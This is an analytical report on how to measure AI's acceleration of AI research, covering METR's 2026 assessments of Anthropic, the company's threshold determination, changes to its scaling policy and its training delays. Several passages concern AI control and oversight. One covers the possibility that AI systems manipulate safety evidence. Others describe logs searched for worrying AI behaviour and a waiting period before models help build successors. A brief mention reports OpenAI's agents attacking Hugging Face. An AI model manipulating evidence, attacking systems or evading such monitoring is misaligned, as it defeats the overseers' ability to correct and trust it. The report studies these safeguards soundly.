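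The formula assumes a particular relationship between code and other work, but changing this assumption has little effect on the estimate. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers would shift towards thinking and spend only about 17 percent of their time coding. AI would then have to speed up coding about 23-fold to explain the eightfold rise. If code can largely replace the other work, researchers would spend about 83 percent of their time coding, and a speed-up of about five times would be enough. The estimate stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 in both cases, and records of how researchers spend their time could show which case is closer to the truth.

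The estimate depends more on the assumption that the new code is as useful as the old. AI may speed up routine code more than critical code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same result. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although that number is very uncertain. The same correction would reduce Anthropic's eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold and the estimate to around 2. Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone.

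An earlier post on Redwood Research's blog was more sceptical. Its guess was that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. A reader objected that companies would then have to accept much lower-quality code, but code can work perfectly and still have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool nobody would have written by hand, which draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other.

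Researchers' output is not the same as the company's pace. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled when Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, asked how much faster the company's researchers would have to work to bring that about (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra, 2026).

She first separates the two sources of progress: more computation for training, and better algorithms that make each unit of computation go further. She assumes that they multiply together and that computation keeps growing at its old rate. The company in Anthropic's example triples both every year, which is 9-fold progress, so double the pace means 81-fold progress in a year. Computation still contributes only a factor of 3, so algorithms must contribute a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), which means improving three times as fast as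 before.

The answer is lower if algorithms normally contribute more than half of the progress. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain. The factors Anthropic used for 2018 to 2024 in its 2025 policy would give about 2.7.

The second step is to work out how much faster research labour must become to produce a given speed-up in algorithms. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so doubling their speed does not double the rate of discovery if the supply of computers for experiments grows no faster than before. Cotra uses the same kind of formula as Kwa and assumes that labour and experiment computing matter equally. The rate of discovery then grows with the square root of labour, so the required speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms.

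| Algorithms' normal share of progress | Algorithms must improve | Researchers must work |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2 times as fast | 4 times as fast |
| Two thirds | 2.5 times as fast | 6.25 times as fast |
| Half | 3 times as fast | 9 times as fast |

The equal weighting is the weakest assumption, because nobody has measured the weights well. If labour had a weight of 0.55, which is Ryan Greenblatt's estimate as quoted by Kwa, the range would fall from 4–9 to about 3.5–7.4. A weight of 0.4 would raise it to about 5.7–15.6. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, so that no amount of labour could make up for a lack of computers, faster researchers could not double the pace.

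Cotra's third step is that faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to hold the new pace. She thinks the speed-up needed after several months of acceleration may be about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain. She means that researchers would do everything ten times as fast, which would achieve more than giving each of them a team of ten, because people in a team have to coordinate.

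She remarks that tenfold fits surprisingly well with the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls. The agreement is weak evidence, since her calculation depends on several guesses and the poll answers were hasty. A large disagreement would have been more informative, because it would have meant that at least one of the figures was wrong.

A company can also start with quantities it can count and use the same arithmetic to estimate the pace it might expect. The table below does this for the hypothetical company that triples both computation and efficiency each year. The calculation gives labour and experiments equal weight and leaves out the third step.

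| Starting figure | Researchers' output | Algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight times as much code | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Survey median, March 2026 | 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

The share of code, staff productivity and the pace of progress are therefore different quantities, and one can rise a lot while another rises modestly. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI's contribution was "well short" of doubling its pace, a month after its staff had reported being four times as productive. Under these assumptions, the two statements are compatible. Kwa's conversion gives a higher pace, about 1.8 times, for the same amount of code, because he uses Greenblatt's weight for labour and does not separate out the computation for training. People can reasonably reach quite different estimates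 of how close a company is to a doubling from the same code records.

### Early signs and late signs

Tests of a model's research skill are leading indicators of a speed-up, because a model has to be able to do the work before it can change the company's pace. However, test scores are hard to convert into a speed-up. One popular score is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. To convert a time horizon into a speed-up, a company would have to record how long its staff spend instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work.

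Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. METR's *Notes* describe a study from March 2026 in which software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. A company that relied on such tests would probably expect an acceleration too early, but that error is tolerable when the tests serve as a warning sign.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics lag. By the time computing efficiency or the overall pace has clearly changed, much of the opportunity to prepare may have gone, as with OpenAI's lagging indicator.

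Records of how the company organises its work probably fall in between. A decision to let AI agents start training runs without approval is dated and comes before any effect on the next model. Growth in the computing power the company's own agents use should also appear before the model is finished. These records do not show how much faster research will become, but a company could use them to decide when to look more closely.

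Even a good set of metrics could miss the most important change. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might do nearly all of the research while one task that only people can do, such as choosing the overall direction, still limits the pace. If AI does its part instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, automating 90 percent of the work makes research 10 times as fast, and automating 95 percent makes it 20 times as fast. By contrast, going from 40 to 45 percent raises the speed by only about 9 percent. Real research would run short of computers well before reaching such speeds, but the pattern is a reason to keep a list of the tasks that still need people and to treat the removal of any major one as a warning.

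All of these comparisons require a baseline, and METR's second trial shows how quickly one can disappear. A company whose staff no longer work without AI can't directly measure how fast they would be without it. It can still keep a dated record of the staff hours, computing and calendar time each project takes now, and compare next year's pace with that.

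## Was the threshold crossed? Anthropic and METR in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, it told investors that it had met its threshold for such research. METR examined the company's evidence at each stage, so the case is an unusually detailed example of a company and an outside evaluator trying to apply a threshold for the pace of development.

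### The February report

Anthropic periodically publishes risk reports, which are arguments about how much risk its models and practices pose. In its February report, it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed this part of the report and concluded in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim.

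METR considered the staff survey weak evidence about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, an error that matters more in a small survey. More fundamentally, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. Anthropic could therefore have been right about full automation and still have missed the kind of acceleration that its new threshold, adopted the same month, was meant to catch.

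METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone, but by May it also had the results of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and no one had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. A company cannot use the absence of such reports when it decides whether to release a model, because that evidence accumulates only after release.

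METR recommended a better survey and other evidence that could serve as leading indicators. It published both its original review and a second version that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers can see what METR told Anthropic before the company revised its text. In the second version, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that Anthropic had relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

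### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, covered February to July and rated the risk from automated research as low. However, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic could no longer use a failed test to prove that a model was below the threshold, so estimates of its pace mattered more.

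By then, crossing the policy's threshold required a doubled pace of progress that was plausibly due in large part to AI and likely to lead to even greater acceleration. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would have without AI. Zinner quotes the company's estimate that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that a speed-up in 2025 had come from causes other than AI, but believed that AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

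METR reviewed this section too, with access to the unredacted report, and published its review on 5 November. It calculated that the private version's figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as writing that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

A company progressing at 1.97 times its old rate makes two years' progress in a year and about six days. That rate is slightly below the threshold of 2, but nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell the difference. Readers of the public report could reasonably have imagined a figure such as 1.4 and concluded that Anthropic was well below the threshold. According to the private figures, the company was at the threshold, as nearly as anyone could tell. Anthropic could have avoided this misunderstanding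 by publishing its best estimate with a range, even if it kept the underlying data private.

METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. These views are compatible, because someone who puts the chance at 40 percent can call a crossing plausible and still think it probably did not happen. A more precise number would not have settled the question, since the policy also has conditions on what causes the acceleration and where it is likely to lead.

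### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a second, broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, said the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

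METR called its access unprecedented. It received data on the main stages of training, the amount of computation Anthropic used for training in each area, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It also saw the company's forecasts for future models and its analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and it interviewed the staff responsible.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval extends well to either side of 2, so the index alone cannot show whether Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled.

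METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks and without certain models. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that almost every version gave a figure of around 2. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one odd benchmark or statistical choice, but any fault in how benchmarks measure progress would affect every version.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic system card gave an estimate of about 1.7, and that adding three unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. Anthropic had finished training these models between July and October, so the public could not have included them in an estimate. An outsider who tracks only released models will see an acceleration late, and later still when a company holds its best models back for safety reasons.

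METR based its overall estimate on the redacted evidence as well as the index. Most of its staff on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and some team members disagreed with the central estimate.

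METR had reasons to expect a lower number. Research tends to have diminishing returns, and progress in AI depends heavily on growth in computing power, so other inputs would have to grow very fast to double the overall pace. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz, and afterwards said he had been seriously wrong. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thought the people who were should ask why they had expected so little.

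### Why more computing does not explain it

Anthropic was using much more computation to train its models in 2026 than a year before. But growth in computation was already contributing to the earlier, slower progress, so it could explain the acceleration only if computation had started to grow faster.

The hypothetical company that triples both its training computation and its efficiency every year makes ninefold progress each year. Its pace stays the same even though it uses far more computation each year. Doubling that pace would mean 81-fold progress in a year. If efficiency still only tripled, the company would have to increase its computation 27-fold in that year.

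A change that large would be obvious in the company's computing records. METR had Anthropic's data on training computation and was confident that faster growth in that computation had not caused the acceleration. An assessor should track computing for experiments separately, because more of it would let researchers test more ideas without making any training run larger.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

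METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports this figure. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this estimate, but 80,000 Hours describes what remains. A burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not easily explain why it had lasted so long. The faster trend also began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

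The timing is weak evidence on its own, since METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. The interviews are more useful because they suggest how AI might have sped up the research. One researcher described finding promising directions "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which ones work. Staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting people. What AI contributed entirely on its own was still minor, but METR saw signs that it would soon matter more.

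Models that mainly assist people cannot replace the research staff, so Anthropic was not close to meeting its threshold that way. It could meet the threshold only through its pace of progress.

The pace must also seem likely to increase further. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and computing for training and experiments, and found no sign that any would prevent further progress within 12 months. It concluded there was a substantial risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident that its latest view would last.

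### What the index can miss

METR gives several reasons its estimate of the acceleration might be too low. Some growth rates appeared to have risen further in the most recent data, and continued automation could raise them again. The index has also sometimes understated changes in what AI achieves outside tests. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mathematics, where benchmark scores have not accelerated much even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

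The estimate could also be too high. METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. The index also concentrates on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as passing software tests.

That last limitation matters for the threshold because Anthropic's policy refers to "aggregate capabilities". Suppose a company's models improve three times as fast as before at checkable tasks and no faster at anything else, such as judging which research idea is worth a month of work. An index mostly of checkable tasks would show an acceleration of nearly three. Weighting the two kinds of ability equally would give an average of two, and giving checkable tasks less weight would put the average below the threshold. Since the policy specifies no weights, the result depends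 partly on the choice of benchmarks.

### What Anthropic redacted and why

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and state whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could also freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

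According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish added that the information was also commercially sensitive. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would have shown others how to go faster and so increased the risks that concerned METR.

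This is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods, but it is less convincing for a summary figure such as 1.97, which would not help a competitor train anything. Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy here, so outsiders cannot tell which redactions it would have made for safety alone.

METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR also depends on the companies' goodwill for any future assessment, which could discourage criticism. In this case, it still publicly criticised Anthropic's August report while the company was preparing to sell shares.

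Releasing all the evidence might not have produced agreement, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. But a second group of qualified readers could show how much the conclusion depends on who interprets the evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that the United States Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Another evaluator could also read it under the same confidentiality terms and publish only its own estimates. If it estimated 1.4 where METR estimated 2, the public would learn that the evaluators disagreed, and the evidence itself would stay confidential.

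### One large jump or a faster trend

The philosopher Toby Ord read the published scores differently, and 80,000 Hours calls his reading the strongest objection it has seen. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord found that the scores showed progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

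One jump can produce a result like this. Suppose a company's score normally rises by 10 points a year, then rises by 19 one year, which looks like a 1.9-fold acceleration. If 5 of those points came from one exceptionally large training run, the underlying rate was 14 points, or 1.4 times the old one. The company will not gain those 5 points again next year unless it makes another jump of the same size.

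Ord's reading does not necessarily contradict METR's finding about computation. A company's training computation can grow steadily over several years and still reach its models in large steps, because the company does not start a much bigger training run every month. A trend measured from just before such a step to soon after it will look too steep.

Later models can help distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting change in the rate of progress. After a one-off jump, scores should resume rising at the old rate from a higher level. Mowshowitz thinks a jump could explain the released models' scores alone, but that the unreleased models rule it out because they continue the steeper trend. They are useful evidence, but Anthropic finished all three within about four months, which is a short time to establish a rate of progress.

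Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and were not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR did report that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The reply is fair to METR, but readers can check only the unredacted evidence, which allows for a figure of 1.4, and have to take the rest on trust.

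Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less closely tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' were. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined this question with public data. According to 80,000 Hours, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

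### How the choice of baseline changes the answer

Whether progress has doubled can depend on which earlier period is used for comparison, even if everyone agrees on the data. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's score rose by 8 points in its first year, 10 in its second and 14 in its third, and is now rising by 20 points a year.

| Baseline | Average gain per year | Current pace compared with it |
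|---|---|---|
| First two years | 9 points | 2.2 times |
| Second year | 10 points | 2.0 times |
| All three years | 10.7 points | 1.9 times |
| Third year | 14 points | 1.4 times |

The current version of Anthropic's policy narrows the choice. One of its two baselines is the fastest pace Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. If the company in the table produced three generations every year and AI contributed little in the third year, its baseline would be 14 points and it would be well short of a doubling. If AI contributed significantly in the third year, that year would not count, the baseline would fall to 10 points, and the company would have exactly doubled its pace. Whether it had crossed the threshold would therefore depend on a judgement about how much AI contributed in the third year.

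Anthropic has to make much the same judgement about 2025. In August it was fairly confident that the speed-up that year had causes other than AI. If the faster pace had lasted for three generations without much help from AI, it would become the baseline, and the company would have to double that pace. But Anthropic and METR both think AI played an important part in sustaining the faster trend, so some of those generations may not count towards the three.

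METR used the period from March 2024 to October 2025 for its overall estimate. That period is sensible for testing whether something changed in late 2025, but METR did not choose it to match the policy. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in those years, which METR says is possible, an earlier or longer period might give a smaller acceleration.

Anthropic's other baseline is the pace it would expect without significant contributions from AI. With METR's 80 percent, doubling that pace is harder than it first appears. If the company's pace has doubled, with AI accounting for 80 percent of the increase and other causes for the rest, it would have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Its actual pace is only about 1.7 times that (2 divided by 1.2). If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80 percent, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double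 the pace without AI.

METR's range reaches 3, so its findings do not exclude a doubling on this measure. The calculation is only one simple way to divide the speed-up among causes that may have reinforced each other. METR's interviews and surveys suggested that AI use alone was doubling the pace, although METR found the results hard to interpret. But the calculation shows that "about twice as fast, mostly because of AI" does not necessarily satisfy the policy.

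Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She described the comparison period as the twelve months before October 2025, although METR's overall estimate goes back to March 2024. The choice of period would matter if progress had already been speeding up before October 2025, because doubling the more recent pace would then require more progress.

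Her conclusion is reasonable if METR's central estimate is right and the earlier period is a fair match for Anthropic's baselines. It also fits the policy's low standard for showing that AI is responsible. McCandlish was more reserved. On the day METR published, he wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, but he did not endorse a particular figure or say that Anthropic had met its threshold.

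### The filings and the determination

Anthropic settled its own position in documents for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to file a prospectus describing the risks to its business. Zinner compared the three versions of the relevant passage.

| Date of filing | What Anthropic wrote about its pace |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
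| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

In the last version, Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also removed an earlier sentence saying that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

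In its system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers.

These two statements can both be true, because the system card is about one model and the determination is about the company's progress over a series of models. Suppose a company is now progressing at 1.8 times its baseline pace and expects its next model to raise this to 2.3 times. Its current model has not doubled the pace, so the company can accurately write in that model's system card that the threshold has not been met. But the policy also counts an expected doubling, so the company as a whole has met the threshold.

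Counting expectations toward a threshold guards against evidence arriving too late, a problem Anthropic described in its filings. Anthropic's admission that it had previously missed an acceleration strengthens the case for acting on a forecast.

But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark score. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them. METR's public assessment supports the company's claim about its overall rate of progress, but readers have to take the rest of the determination largely on trust.

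The determination is more credible because it went against Anthropic's interest in one respect, since meeting the threshold gives the company more to do under its own policy. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, also notes about another passage in the prospectus that false statements in such a document carry legal risk. Yet companies have reasons to warn investors liberally about risks, since a warning offers some protection if things go wrong later. A claim that AI is about to speed up a company's research dramatically might also make its shares more attractive. These incentives don't make the determination wrong, but they do make a prospectus a poor substitute for a technical explanation.

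On 5 November, McCandlish said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its policy. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic also said it planned to publish more soon on trends in acceleration, and in the final filing it wrote that it was still assessing the underlying data. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

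For others to judge the determination, Anthropic would have to publish its estimate of the current pace, with a range, both baselines, and the part of the acceleration it attributes to AI. It would also need to publish the forecast and the date by which it expects the doubling, so that outsiders could later compare the forecast with what happened. It could publish all these numbers without describing the research methods behind them.

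On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to, according to techtrenches.dev. At the same time, he announced a delay to the company's next large training run.

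## What Anthropic changed before and after its threshold was met

Meeting the threshold did not clearly oblige Anthropic to delay anything. In its policy, Anthropic lists safety work it plans to do once AI automates research, but it promises to hold back a model only if its competitors are in certain positions. The policy contained a stricter promise until February 2026.

### The promise Anthropic gave up

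When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it kept its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The promise applied whatever other companies did. If a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to use a stopgap, such as weakening the model or postponing its release, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

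The policy faced a test in February 2025, when members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to launch on time, because rivals were rushing out their own models and the company was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei told the team to take the time it needed for rigorous tests, a decision he called painful. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic launched it only days late.

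Version 3.0 replaced the promise on 24 February 2026. For each threshold, the policy now lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do, and those it thinks every leading developer would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic does not commit to adopting the second set unilaterally. The company must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safeguards, and a risk report every three to six months. In each risk report, it must discuss whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry.

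Anthropic explained the rewrite by reviewing what had and had not worked. The old policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers, and the level 3 protections had proved affordable. But the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and a company that is unsure whether its model is dangerous has a weak case for asking rivals and governments to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at the highest levels. Anthropic cited RAND, which judged its own top security standard, meant to stop priority operations by the most capable states, to be "currently not possible".

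The policy gives competition as the main reason. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on the most capable models. On this view, the pause could leave the world less safe.

The rewrite invites the charge that Anthropic withdrew a promise as it began to bind. The change log gives this charge some support.

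| Date | What Anthropic changed | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one | Two months before it first activated level 3 protections |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security must stop | The month it activated them |
| February 2026 | Dropped the unconditional promise of adequate safeguards | Two weeks after it said that the lower research-automation level was getting hard to rule out |
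| July 2026 | Narrowed the research-automation threshold | Four months before it determined that it had met the threshold |

Anthropic gave a reason each time. In May 2025, for example, it argued that the weapons danger came mainly from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft by an insider. The timing does not prove a bad motive, because a company learns most about a threshold as it gets close to it. The log also records changes in the other direction, such as new powers for the company's oversight trust in April 2026. But a promise is of little use if the company tends to relax it whenever it is about to become burdensome.

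Anthropic defends the change by saying that it acted openly and before it reached the higher levels. It rejected the option of defining the safeguards for those levels so loosely that they would be easy to meet, because this would be contrary to the spirit of the policy. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but it acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept its promise and added an escape clause, like the one METR suggested in 2023, that let it continue only if it could show that rivals made stopping dangerous. Version 3.0 instead makes continuing the default, unless the evidence about Anthropic's rivals meets certain conditions.

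### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the research-automation threshold.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. It must then at least match their overall level of protection before it continues. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

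Neither promise covers what may be the most likely situation, in which a rival is close behind and outsiders know little about its safeguards. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. If so, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up. The second promise is also hard to trigger because it requires good evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four, each with an independent 70 percent chance of being able to show that its safeguards were strong, the chance that all four could do so would be about 24 percent (0.7^4).

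A lack of information therefore favours continuing over pausing. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement. In April 2026, it added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This allows the company to be more cautious than its promises require, without obliging it to be.

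### What the policy plans for automated research

Anthropic recommends that any developer in the industry at this threshold be able to argue convincingly that neither attackers backed by leading states nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. By then, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind these arguments, so the developer has to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

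Version 3.4 gives a different list of what Anthropic itself plans to do.

| Planned response | Commitment or aim |
|---|---|
| Complete research projects on unconventional ways to protect its systems from the best-resourced attackers | Aim |
| Keep central logs of all critical AI development activity, and have AI search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that departs from Claude's published constitution | Aim |
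| Assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying its internal workings, and test the assessment methods | Partly a commitment, since every risk report must include alignment evaluations, but the methods are an aim |
| Make its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward programme together | Aim |
| Publish the status of this work in risk reports | Commitment |
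| Have an outside expert review those reports | Commitment if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information |

The policy is unclear about whether these items are commitments. It introduces the list with "We will", and a footnote describes the items as commitments drawn from other parts of the policy and related documents. But most of them match goals in the roadmap, and the policy's introduction calls roadmap goals "not hard commitments".

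A published goal can still put pressure on a company. Anthropic promises to try not to lower goals merely because it cannot reach them, and it has to discuss missed goals in its risk reports. If, for example, it had planned to log all critical development activity by a certain date and had managed only 80 percent, it would have to admit the shortfall but could go on training models.

The 2025 policy required protection against theft by states at the upper research-automation level. In version 3.4, security of roughly that standard appears among the recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic itself plans to do research that might make such security possible. The company says it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk at this threshold but cannot guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be. It is more confident about the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons,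 where it already has working safeguards and expects to keep meeting its own recommendations.

The reporting duties are firmer, but the reports may come late. Anthropic published its last risk report on 14 August, so the next one is due by mid-February 2027. By then, the company may have started its next large training run. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company poses much greater risks from automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. The November determination might not have triggered that deadline, because Anthropic based it on what it expected from future models.

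### What Anthropic did

Anthropic began to slow down before it announced that it had met the threshold. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave two reasons for slowing the whole industry: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

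On 30 November he also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had started confining its most sensitive models to computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

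*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Delaying internal use may matter more than delaying a launch for a company worried about automated research, because a model has to be in use inside the company to speed up its research. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

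Anthropic appears not to have tied any of these steps to its threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents them as first steps towards voluntarily following a law he proposes. He described the delay as proactive and said no safety or security incident had prompted it. The policy's plan for the threshold does not include delaying training, although some of the security and alignment work resembles the plan.

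The threshold may still have influenced the decision. Anthropic had told investors only weeks earlier that it had met the threshold, and the acceleration that worried Amodei in September is what the threshold is supposed to detect. But if the threshold played a part, it did so by informing the company's leaders. The episode is therefore weak evidence that an if-then commitment works, and outsiders cannot use it to predict what Anthropic would do if its pace doubled again.

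### A wait of 14 days

The step that deals most directly with recursive self-improvement is a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make the next generation more capable. Mynavi News describes this as a trial. Safety and security research is exempt once Anthropic has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. The wait gives people time to study the model before it is used to develop its successor. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait. He wants a law to require about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

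The effect depends on how fast the company is moving. Suppose a company used to take 140 days to produce a new generation of models and now takes 70 with AI's help. The table assumes that work on the next generation stops completely during the wait. The last column shows how many generations the company could produce in a year if AI reduced research time to zero.

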